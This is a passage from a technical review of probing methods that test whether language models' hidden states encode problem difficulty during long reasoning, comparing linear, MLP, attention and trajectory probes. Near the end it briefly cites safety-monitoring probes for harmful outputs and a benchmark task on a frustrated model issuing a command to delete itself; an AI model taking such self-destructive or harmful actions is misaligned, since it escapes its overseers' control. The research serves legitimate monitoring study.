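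Another test by Subhnil and colleagues comes closer to measuring difficulty. They used a classifier to tell, from one failed trace per problem, whether the problem was out of the model's reach from the start or the attempt went irrecoverably wrong partway. The classifier did better with activations from a transcoder, a wide network that imitates part of one of the model's layers, than with the hidden states themselves. With transcoder activations, it beat the best baseline that didn't use hidden states by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. The transcoder applies a non-linear function to information in the hidden state, so a non-linear step may make difficulty information easier to read here. But the transcoder's output is 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden state, and they did not test random features of the same width, so the extra width alone might explain the improvement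 over hidden states.

Removing a confounding variable is also harder with a non-linear probe. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they subtracted the part of the hidden states that could be linearly predicted from the source dataset, number of answer options and response length. Each type of problem came from its own dataset, so subtracting what the source predicted was bound to remove the differences between types as well. A study of difficulty would have the same flaw if it took its easy problems from GSM8K and its hard ones from olympiads.

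This kind of subtraction doesn't stop a non-linear probe from using the variable. Suppose one entry of the state equals $Lr$, where $L$ is the trace length and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The entry has no linear relationship with length, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged, but its square is $L^2$, so a quadratic probe could still read length from it. Testing on problems with similar trace lengths avoids this.

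### Description length and learning curves

Two probes can have the same final score even though one needed far more data to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The easier the labels are to predict from the states, the fewer bits this takes.

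In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The $n_1$ labels in the first block cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\,\sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $B_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ blocks, and $q_i$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the true label. A probe that learns quickly gives a shorter message.

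Suppose 640 problems are each labeled hard or easy. The table shows the average bits per problem in each block for two made-up probes.

| Training problems so far | Problems in the next block | Fast-learning probe | Slow-learning probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 320 | 320 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Total bits** | | **344** | **432** |

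Both probes predict the last block equally well, but the slow one needs 88 more bits overall. If a probe trained at an early position learned like the fast one and a probe trained at a late position learned like the slow one, difficulty would still be readable late in the trace but harder to extract. A score measured only after training on the full set would not show this difference.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished real tags from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the real tags took only 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random tags.

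The same calculation produces a learning curve, which is the score at each amount of training data. If an MLP's score is still rising when all the training problems have been used, its final score is a poor measure of what the states contain. A flat curve is more informative, but it can still mislead because an MLP can't detect some patterns until it has enough examples.

### Planting a signal the probe should find

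An MLP probe's failure to find difficulty is informative only if the same procedure can find a non-linear signal when there is one. The artificial-signal test described earlier for linear probes can check this if the added signal is non-linear.

One way to plant such a signal is to choose two directions in the hidden state. Let $p$ and $q$ be a state's coordinates along them, measured from their medians, and let $y$ be $+1$ for hard problems and $-1$ for easy ones. For each problem, draw a sign $s$ that equals $y$ with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and $-y$ otherwise. Then replace $q$ with

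$$q' = |q| \cdot s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(p)$$

The new coordinate has the same magnitude as the old one, but its sign may differ. The product $pq'$ now has the sign $s$, so a probe that learned this pattern could predict difficulty with a correlation of $\rho$. If $|q|$ is unrelated to the sign of $p$, the new coordinate alone is uncorrelated with difficulty. A linear probe should therefore do no better than before the change, which is worth checking.

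With $\rho = 0.5$, the sign of $pq'$ matches the label for 75% of problems, but the pattern can still be hard to find. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the product $pq'$ has a correlation of about 0.32 with the label. Across 500 problems, an unrelated product would typically have a chance correlation of about ±0.045. But among 6.4 million products, the largest chance correlation would be roughly 0.25, only slightly below the planted product's 0.32. If PCA first reduces the states to 50 numbers, there are only 1,225 products of different entries, and the largest chance correlation is about 0.15. This makes the signal much easier to find, provided that PCA keeps both directions.

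For this reason, the researcher should plant signals both in directions where the states vary a lot and in directions where they vary little. An MLP might recover the planted signal in 19 of 20 attempts along high-variance directions and in none along low-variance ones. If the MLP then finds nothing with the real labels, that is evidence against a similar signal in the high-variance directions, but not in the low-variance ones. The test covers only the kinds of signal the researcher plants, so it can't rule out non-linear information in general.

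### Hyperbolic probes

Some probes change how they measure the distance between states. Hyperbolic space has more room towards its edge than ordinary Euclidean space, which makes it a good fit for branching trees. In one standard version, the Poincaré ball, all points are less than 1 from the center, and the distance between two points is

$$d(x, y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

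Points at radius 0 and 0.1 on the same line are 0.20 apart, while points at 0.85 and 0.95 are 1.15 apart.

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares hyperbolic and Euclidean probes on logic puzzles that take one to five steps. Each probe is trained to map hidden states into a five-dimensional space where distances match differences in reasoning depth. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, by the same author, gives the scores. In the final layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the Spearman correlation was 0.967 for the hyperbolic probe and 0.488 for the Euclidean one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no special training for reasoning, the scores were 0.967 and 0.955.

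The author concludes that the reasoning model's states are better suited to hyperbolic geometry. This is hard to establish from the comparison because depth is a single number and fits on a straight line in either space. The difference may instead come from scale. Between layers 25 and 27, the variance in the length of the reasoning model's state vectors roughly tripled. That could disrupt Euclidean distances, whereas mapping the states into a ball limits how far apart they can be. Repeating the Euclidean test with every state scaled to the same length would check whether scale explains the difference.

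The Euclidean probe also scored about 0.97 at layer 21 of the same model, so a researcher who scanned the layers would have found the information with that probe alone. The study compares layers rather than positions along a trace, and its texts averaged only about 300 tokens. It therefore provides little evidence about whether difficulty becomes encoded non-linearly after thousands of tokens.

*HPS*, a small open-source project on detecting harmful prompts, has a better-matched control. It compares two probes that differ only in an extra hyperbolic coordinate given to one of them, and they perform equally well. Hyperbolic distance did help there with ranking categories of harm, which form a hierarchy. Difficulty is usually measured on a single scale, so there is little reason to expect hyperbolic distance to help with it.

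### When the MLP does better

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found a performance gap between linear and non-linear probes, though the probes weren't predicting difficulty. The study altered one step in a solution by Gemma 2 9B, and the label was whether the model ignored the change, corrected it or carried the error forward. The probes received hidden states from three positions around the altered step, reduced by PCA to 128 numbers.

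A linear probe and an MLP with 256 hidden units both predicted whether the model would ignore the change with about 80% accuracy. When predicting which of the three outcomes would occur, the MLP reached 75.3%, about seven percentage points more than the linear probe. The linear probe was barely better than always guessing the most common outcome, which would have scored about 67%. The MLP also predicted carried-forward errors better than the linear probe in layers 10 to 30, with a peak accuracy of 86.2%.

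Part of the gap may come from how the training examples were weighted. The linear probe was trained with equal total weight on each outcome, which tends to lower overall accuracy when 67% of the examples share one outcome. The listed settings for the MLP include no such weighting. Training both probes with the same weights and comparing their AUROC would show how much of the gap comes from non-linear information.

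The labels affected accuracy more than the type of probe did. With the original labels, the three-way probe was 99.9% accurate, but those labels partly reflected which kind of change the researchers had made, which the probe could easily detect. After the researchers corrected this flaw in how they classified outcomes, accuracy on the same hidden states fell to 75.0%.

### GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort

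Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes for difficulty on GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They trained each probe to predict whether the most common of the model's five answers to a problem would be right. As effort increased, the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64, while the MLP's fell from 0.79 to 0.67 and then rose to 0.76.

For success rate and human difficulty on the AMC problems, the Spearman correlations were:

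| Label and predictor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, MLP | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Success rate, words of the problem (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, MLP | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

For majority-vote success, Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning causes "representation drift", in which the signal survives but becomes less linear. For the success rate, where the MLP did worse than the linear probe, they suggest that the signal may become "genuinely less accessible rather than merely nonlinear".

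Neither result can show what reasoning does to hidden states, because the study never probed the model during generation.

The MLP's apparent recovery at high effort also disappears in the results for individual test sets:

| Test set | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | MLP, low effort | MLP, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.763 | 0.610 |
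| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.769 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

At high effort, the MLP is worse than the linear probe on both large sets. Its higher average comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. The same set accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the linear probe's average. On MATH, the linear probe doesn't decline at all. (For medium effort, the paper lists an MLP score of 0.25 on MATH, but its own average requires about 0.82, so this is probably a misprint.)

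The AIME set has only two failures at high effort, which gives 56 success–failure pairs. The linear probe ordered 21 of them correctly and the MLP about 48. A probe that ranked the problems at random would do at least as well as the MLP nearly 6% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, three linear probes trained on different datasets scored 0.21, 0.29 and 0.68 on AIME for the same model and effort setting. The range of those scores is almost as wide as the gap between the linear probe's 0.375 and the MLP's 0.858. The AIME result is therefore no evidence that the signal became non-linear.

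The success-rate results don't show that information disappeared either. At high effort, a linear probe reached a correlation of 0.40, while the MLP reached 0.11. The MLP could have represented the same function as the linear probe, so its lower score must reflect a bad fit.

The amount of training data makes this unsurprising. GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states have 2,880 entries, so an MLP with 256 hidden units has

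$$2{,}880 \times 256 + 256 + 256 + 1 = 737{,}793$$

adjustable numbers, or about 1,150 for each of the 640 AMC training problems. The linear probe also has more weights than there are problems, 2,880 in all, but ridge regression copes well with that. The MLP relied on a weight penalty and early stopping, with only 160 problems to tell it when to stop.

The MLP also failed badly on one of the coding models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with 458 training problems and a 14% success rate, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. For the 7B version, the scores were 0.90 and 0.89. The MLP's training probably went wrong on the 3B model, since the information was easy to read with a linear probe.

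GPT-OSS-20B's human-difficulty scores work like the planted-signal test but with a naturally occurring signal, though a linear one. The MLP reached 0.80 at high effort, so it could learn from these states when the labels were good, but it scored below the linear probe at every effort level. The success rates were probably harder to predict because each came from only five runs, and at high effort the model solved most of the problems.

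The predictor that uses only the words of the problem gives the strongest evidence about the cause. Its correlation with the success rate fell by 0.17 between low and high effort, almost as much as the linear probe's (0.18), even though it never receives the hidden states. This suggests that success itself became harder to predict, because the labels were noisier or the failures less regular. That would explain the probe's drop without any change in how the hidden states encode success.

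For majority-vote success on AMC problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the word-based predictor's from 0.69 to 0.63. With 2,975 test problems, this decline is unlikely to be due to chance, and the linear probe's somewhat larger drop could reflect a small change in the hidden states. The MLP's scores can't show whether the states changed, because all three listed for AMC are identical to the linear probe's to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

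A fairer comparison would fit the linear probe, freeze it, and add a small MLP trained to predict the probe's errors, with the MLP's output starting at zero. If the MLP learns nothing useful, early stopping should keep the combined score close to the linear probe's. An improvement on held-out problems would be evidence of non-linear information, provided a text baseline with the same flexibility doesn't improve as much. The same design would work on hidden states from thousands of tokens into a trace.

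## Combining many positions

A faint signal is hard to detect in a single late hidden state. That state also reflects the token the model has just written, the step it is on and much else, so difficulty may account for only a small share of its variation. A multi-position probe, which combines several states from the same trace, can detect difficulty that is too faint to read at any one position or is spread over several. However, it can also use more features that merely correlate with difficulty.

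### Averaging

Suppose that at every position in a stretch of reasoning, one direction in the hidden state holds difficulty plus unrelated variation. Difficulty has a variance of 1 and the unrelated part has a variance of 9. A linear probe at one position then has an R² of $1/(1+9) = 0.10$. Averaging $m$ states leaves difficulty intact, because it is the same at every position, while the unrelated part shrinks. If any two positions' unrelated parts have a correlation of $c$, the result is

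$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 9\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)}$$

| Positions averaged | Independent ($c=0$) | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Averaging ten hidden states turns a signal that a small study could miss into one that is hard to overlook if the variation unrelated to difficulty is independent across positions. If that variation has a correlation of 0.5 between positions, averaging hardly helps. Averaging also cannot remove unrelated variation that lasts for the entire trace, such as the problem's notation.

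Other variation fades over tens of tokens, so the spacing of the positions matters. If its correlation is 0.9 between neighboring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, ten consecutive tokens give an R² of 0.13, while ten tokens spaced 50 apart give about 0.52.

Averaging also helps distinguish a faint linear signal from a non-linear one. In the earlier toy code $(a, b)$, where difficulty is the product $ab$, averaging any number of positions leaves the entries uncorrelated with difficulty, so a linear probe's R² stays at zero. If the R² rises as the window widens, there is a linear signal somewhere in the window. A flat curve is less informative, because the code could be non-linear, the unrelated variation could be strongly correlated across positions, or the direction could change sign partway through, so that the signal cancels in the average.

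A probe can read difficulty from the product code if it averages products of entries instead of the entries themselves. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which measures how the entries of the state vary together across positions. In the toy code, the average of $ab$ is exactly the difficulty, even if a new coin toss sets $a$ at every token. If covariance pooling succeeds on states where linear averaging fails, that is evidence of a non-linear code.

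A probe should be fitted to the kind of input it will score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, used them to score every token, and kept the highest score. This did worse than reading the last token alone, because the directions didn't transfer to the other tokens. If the probe will score an average of hidden states, the researcher should average the states first and then fit the weights.

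Rounding errors can also make an average inaccurate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a running sum of ones stops at 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256. The average of several thousand states can therefore be badly wrong unless the sum is kept in a more precise format.

### Probes that weight positions differently

Averaging gives every position equal weight, so if one position in 100 holds a clear signal and the rest hold none, the average nearly erases it. More flexible probes avoid this but have more parameters to fit. The table assumes hidden states with 3,584 entries and, for concatenation, ten positions.

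| Probe | What it can detect | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average | A faint signal in a stable direction | 3,585 |
| Attention probe | A signal at positions that differ between traces | 7,169 |
| Linear probe on concatenated states | A direction that differs between fixed positions | 35,841 |
| Recurrent network with 64 units | The order of events | About 700,000 |
| Covariance pooling | Products of entries | About 6.4 million |

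Concatenation joins the states end to end and gives each position its own weights. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concatenated three positions, giving 10,752 numbers per example. Leaving out positions changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the positions were largely redundant. Positions thousands of tokens apart might differ more. But concatenation only works if the tenth position plays a similar role in every trace, which is doubtful when the model is checking its answer there in one trace and still setting up equations in another.

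An attention probe learns where to look. For the positions $j$ in a window $W$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{j \in W} \alpha_j\, v^\top h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_{m \in W}\exp(q^\top h_m)}$$

The vector $q$ sets how much weight each position gets, and $v$ sets what the probe reads there. Both are the same for every problem, but the weights $\alpha_j$ depend on the states. If $q$ is zero, all the weights are equal and the probe is a linear probe on the average of the states. *ReLope* (2026), which uses an attention probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, starts $q$ near zero so that training begins close to an average.

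In long windows, each position gets a smaller share of the weight. If $q^\top h_j$ is 5 higher at one informative position than at all the others, that position gets 60% of the weight in a window of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a window of 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and replaced the weighted average with the single highest score.

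An attention probe needs data to learn which positions to weight, and it can do worse than a linear probe on the average hidden state. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it consistently did worse at predicting a safety classifier's labels. Balancing the two classes helped a lot but didn't close the gap. With a few hundred problems, the average is the safer first choice for difficulty, and an attention probe is worth adding if it beats the average on held-out problems.

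Attention probes have worked well on long reasoning traces when there was more data. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 5,280 general-knowledge questions to test whether probes could predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would finally choose. Linear probes at single positions stayed near chance at every layer, while attention probes over the reasoning so far succeeded. This is the clearest published case of a multi-position probe finding information that single-position probes miss. However, the probes predicted the model's answer rather than the problem's difficulty, and comparing attention probes with single-position probes can't show how much of the improvement would have come from simply averaging across positions.

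None of the linear options in the table solves the toy case where $a$ sits at one position and $b$ at another, but a small non-linear step does. The average of the two entries is $+1$ or $-1$ for hard problems and 0 for easy ones, so squaring it recovers difficulty.

### What else the probe can read

The biggest risk is including the prompt. Its hidden states never change, so an attention probe with access to them will detect difficulty from them and score high at token 5,000, even if the later states no longer encode it.

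A window that leaves out the prompt but starts at the first reasoning token still includes the earliest states, which reflect the problem strongly. In the averaging example, suppose only the first 100 reasoning tokens carry the signal. Averaging over the first 1,000 tokens dilutes the signal to a tenth of its size, but it also shrinks the unrelated variation, so R² is still 0.53. A running average can therefore still predict difficulty long after the signal has disappeared from the current states. A running maximum has the same problem. Measuring loss requires a window that moves with the position, such as tokens 4,801 to 5,000 at position 5,000.

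A fixed window also prevents the probe from using trace length as a proxy for difficulty. If a probe assigns each token a random score and keeps the highest, that maximum grows with the number of tokens. For independent scores from a standard normal distribution, it averages about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and 3.9 over 10,000. Harder problems have longer traces, so this probe would rank problems by difficulty even if no hidden state contained information about it. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probe on randomly chosen prefixes of each trace to discourage it from relying on length.

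Even in a fixed window, the states may show whether the model is near the end. Comparing problems with similar total length controls for this but, like the length correction described earlier, discards some real signal. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for testing methods that interpret a model's written reasoning. In one task, the label was whether a trace was unusually long for its prompt. They paired long and short traces with word counts in the same 500-word band, after which the average lengths of the two groups differed by only 2.4%. For a numerical difficulty label, a researcher can compute the Spearman correlation within each band and average the results.

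Words of doubt are harder to exclude, because they are part of the model's reasoning. A trace on a hard problem has more phrases like "wait" and "that can't be right", and averaging over a few hundred tokens gives a good estimate of how common they are. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect errors planted in a text, shows how much averaging can pick up from the text. At the earliest layer, a probe on the last token was near chance, while a probe on the average had an AUROC of about 0.91. At the best layers, the two methods performed almost equally well (0.986 for the average and 0.991 for the last token in one model). States at the earliest layer hold little context, so an average there may work much like a word count.

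The remedy is to train a second predictor on the text alone, with the same problems and the same splits. What it should be given depends on the comparison:

- If it reads only the window and the hidden-state probe beats it, the states probably carry information from before the window.
- If it reads the prompt and the entire trace so far, it has at least as much information as the states do. A hidden-state probe that still wins shows that the model has made difficulty easier to read, not that the states know something the text doesn't.

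The text predictor also has to be strong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* first compared hidden states with surface features of the text, among answers that hadn't yet stated a result. The hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, while the surface features had 0.515, close to guessing. But the surface features left out the depth of the proof and the length of the prompt, and the hidden states' lead disappeared in the comparison with question features described earlier.

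A baseline can predict success well without using the solution's text or the model's hidden states. Bulut predicted the outcomes of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes that predict success have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a text baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead when the two know different things. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to the probe as an extra input. If $B$ is the baseline and $H$ the hidden states, the result is

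$$\mathrm{Score}([B; H]) - \mathrm{Score}([B; 0])$$

The zeros take the place of the hidden states in the second probe. The hidden states are scored only on the information they add to the baseline, so they are not penalized for lacking information the baseline already supplies.

Suppose 70% of the variance in difficulty comes from a problem's topic, which its words reveal, and 30% from how hard the problem is compared with others on that topic. Suppose also that the state at the end of the prompt encodes both parts, and a state late in the reasoning encodes only the second.

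| | End of prompt | Late in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Minus the R² of the words | 0.30 | -0.40 |
| Conditional score | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The conditional score shows that the hidden state has lost only information about difficulty that is also available from the text, although the probe's own score suggests a steep loss.

Hewitt and colleagues found something similar across layers instead of positions. In RoBERTa, an older language model, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. When they conditioned on the input layer, which represents each word without its context, the information not already in that layer lasted much deeper into the network. In ELMo, conditioning shrank the apparent fall between two layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It made no difference to the trends for named entities or sentiment, so it doesn't always reduce an apparent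 decline.

A convenient baseline for difficulty is the text predictor's estimate, a single number for each problem. That estimate has to come from a predictor that wasn't trained on the problem, or it will look more reliable in training than it is. It should also bypass any PCA. In some of the comparisons in *Operational Proto-Introspection*, compressing text features and hidden states together left the combined probe with the same score as a probe on the hidden states alone.

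The prompt's hidden state would be a bad baseline here because it already predicts difficulty well. A late state could encode difficulty perfectly and still add almost nothing to the prediction. That comparison would show whether reasoning has added information about difficulty, but a low score would not show whether any had been lost.

Bulut used the same design to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The baseline contained each problem's human difficulty level, its topic, five counts from its text and the model's identity. Adding fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, some of them computed from hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, so the 95% interval for the change was wide, from -0.05 to 0.17. Because the baseline already included human difficulty, the hidden states could encode difficulty fully without raising the AUROC.

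### Attention probes on the interpretability tasks

Ivanova and colleagues released tasks that are useful for testing attention probes because each has a text baseline and a second test set from a different domain. None of the tasks involves predicting a problem's difficulty. The closest is probably answer entropy, which measures how undecided the model is partway through a multiple-choice question. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B at the end of each sentence, made it answer immediately, and computed the entropy of its probabilities for the options.

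On new questions from the same sources, the attention probe had an R² of 0.42. GPT-5.2 reached 0.25 by reading the text, and a word-based predictor (TF-IDF) reached 0.15. Linear probes did worse than guessing the average. So hidden states from many positions contained usable information about the model's indecision that single states and simple text predictors didn't provide.

On four other datasets, the attention probe's median R² was -0.88. The signal may still have been present, since R² also penalizes estimates on the wrong scale. The model's average entropy, which is lower when it is more decided, was 0.03 on a reading-comprehension set and 0.45 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Spearman correlations would show whether the probe still ranked moments correctly by how undecided the model was. The more than 12,000 training examples also came from only 43 questions, and the same-source test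 set had ten questions.

Attention probes were not consistently better on the other tasks. They transferred best at detecting whether a hint had swayed the model, but linear probes beat them at predicting whether a frustrated model would issue a command to delete itself. On the task about unusually long traces, the attention probe matched the best language-model readers. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the probe may have measured the amount of self-checking and doubt in the trace. A difficulty probe could also be measuring self-checking and doubt.

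### Probe trajectories

The series of a probe's scores along a trace may be more informative than any single score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes that predict harmful responses and wrong answers at every token of seven reasoning models' traces. They then trained a classifier on features of each series, such as its average, its trend and how often it crossed its mean.

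Pooling across tokens made the biggest difference. For predicting harmful responses, probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for max pooling. The average-pooling figure needs some caution, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead report near-random performance for average pooling in the abstract listed by ICML, which covers four models. The last-token score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a single reading depended heavily on which token it came from. This is a good reason to distrust any single point on a position curve for difficulty.

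The trajectory features helped where the ordinary pooled probe was weak. They added 21.7 points on average in the 34 of 112 combinations of training and test data where that probe scored below 70 out of 100. They also did better than a small convolutional network trained on the same series, which suggests that hand-made features suit limited data better than a learned sequence model does.

The gains for mathematical errors were smaller. The features added 6.3 points when the classifier was tested on a branch of mathematics left out of its training. They added nothing for the five Qwen and Llama models in transfer between GSM8K and MATH. The two Gemma models gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K, but pooled probes there scored as low as 31. Simply reversing the ranking would raise a score of 31 to 69, so the largest gains overstate how much new information the trajectory holds.

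These results can't show whether the hidden states still encode difficulty after long reasoning. The features cover the prompt as well as the trace, and each score uses a running maximum, which can preserve early information to the end. The classifier for mathematical errors also did almost as well with the first 5% of the trace as with all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that faulty reasoning is unstable from the start, but the classifier could also be detecting the problem's difficulty from the prompt and the opening lines. A baseline that used only the question would help separate the two explanations.

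### The shape of the path

Instead of asking what the states encode, Gjølbye and colleagues measured the path they take. They sampled the state at one layer every ten tokens, giving $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$, and defined directness as the distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that ends where it began has a directness of 0. Length alone makes paths less direct. If every step went in a random direction, directness would be about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.10 for a 1,000-token trace and 0.03 for a 10,000-token one.

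On programming problems, the raw correlation between directness and pooled model difficulty had a median of -0.73 in the reasoning models. To remove the effect of length, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted directness from the logarithm of the token count and correlated the remainder with difficulty. The sign flipped:

| Problems | Reasoning models, after correction | Instruction-tuned models, after correction |
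|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | -0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | -0.11 |
| Satisfiability puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

On harder programming problems, the reasoning models took straighter paths than the length of their traces would predict, but the instruction-tuned models didn't. Both groups showed this effect about equally on the satisfiability puzzles, and neither showed much of it in mathematics.

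A flip from -0.73 to +0.41 should make a reader cautious about the correction. With ordinary Pearson correlations, the corrected value is

$$\rho_\perp = \frac{r_{Dy} - r_{DN}\,r_{yN}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{DN}^2}}$$

where $r_{Dy}$ is the raw correlation between directness and difficulty, and $r_{DN}$ and $r_{yN}$ are their correlations with log length. Suppose $r_{DN}$ is -0.95 and $r_{yN}$ is 0.90. The corrected value is then +0.40. If $r_{yN}$ were 0.80 instead, it would be only +0.10. The numerator is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in how the correction treats length can change the answer a great deal.

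Gjølbye and colleagues checked this by trying three other corrections and comparing the corrected values with their original ones. Using $1/\sqrt{N}$ in place of the logarithm gave close agreement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The correlation was -0.003 when they took logarithms of both directness and length, and -0.62 when they compared traces within bands of similar length. These last two results are worrying, especially the second, because length bands assume the least about how directness depends on length. The gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on programming problems varied in size but persisted under all four corrections. That gap is the safest part of the finding, and the value of +0.41 shouldn't be relied on much.

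They also measured how unevenly the path bends. After correction, reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of -0.52 between difficulty and unevenness. Results for this measure were more consistent across the four corrections, but the median still ranged from -0.50 to -0.02. The measure also remained moderately correlated with length after the main correction.

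Besides length, another concern is that the shape of the path may reflect what the model writes. Three language models labeled each sentence of the programming traces. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, how often the model changed strategy and how often it expressed doubt each accounted statistically for most or all of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. The pattern was weaker in QwQ-32B, and in Phi-4-Reasoning the strongest link was with checking results. A text predictor that counted such sentences might therefore recover much of the same information.

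Furuya and Tanimura (2026) had the same problem with length in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. Their statistic averages the size of the change in the hidden state from token to token, giving more weight to the layers that transform the state most. It predicted correct answers well in reasoning models, but so did the number of tokens. The statistic still predicted correctness among traces of similar length from Qwen3-4B, so length probably doesn't fully explain the result. But correctness depends on difficulty, so the statistic may partly measure how hard the problem was.

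Directness can't show whether late states encode difficulty, because it is a property of the path and no single state has to contain it. On programming problems, the link between directness and difficulty was already at full strength in the first 10% of the trace, and it remained after Gjølbye and colleagues erased the linearly readable difficulty information from the states. A better test would compute directness in late windows with the same number of tokens for every problem, which would remove the mechanical effect of length without any regression. Gjølbye and colleagues computed it in 100-token windows, but only to compare stretches with many and few changes of strategy.

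## Testing whether the model carries and uses the information

A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a hidden state, which may differ from what the model uses. Suppose a state is $(y, r)$, where $y$ is difficulty, and the later layers use only $r$. A linear probe could predict difficulty perfectly, but changing $y$ would not affect the model's output. A model might also use difficulty information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

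To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to change its internal states or computations and measure the effect. They can erase the difficulty information, push the states towards "harder" or "easier", copy a state into another run, or stop late positions from attending to the prompt. Blocking attention most directly tests whether late states carry difficulty information forward or the model retrieves it again from the prompt.

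### Erasing what a linear probe can read

The simplest way to erase difficulty is to fit a linear probe with weights $w$ and remove the part of each state that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe then gives the same estimate for every problem, but a new probe trained on the erased states may still succeed by using other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the two steps, training a probe and erasing the direction it uses, until no new probe does better than guessing. This method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes one direction per round when the label is a number.

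INLP guarantees only that linear probes will fail. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy.

*LEACE* (2023) reaches the linear guarantee in a single step. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every class or, equivalently, every entry of the state has zero covariance with the label. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average state, so when the average states match, the average outputs do too. For any convex loss, such as squared error, the average loss is at least the loss of the average output, so always guessing that average output does at least as well.

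The covariance condition also works for numerical difficulty. Let $c$ be the covariance of each entry with difficulty, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the entries, $\Sigma^+$ its pseudoinverse and $\mu$ the average state. The LEACE edit is then

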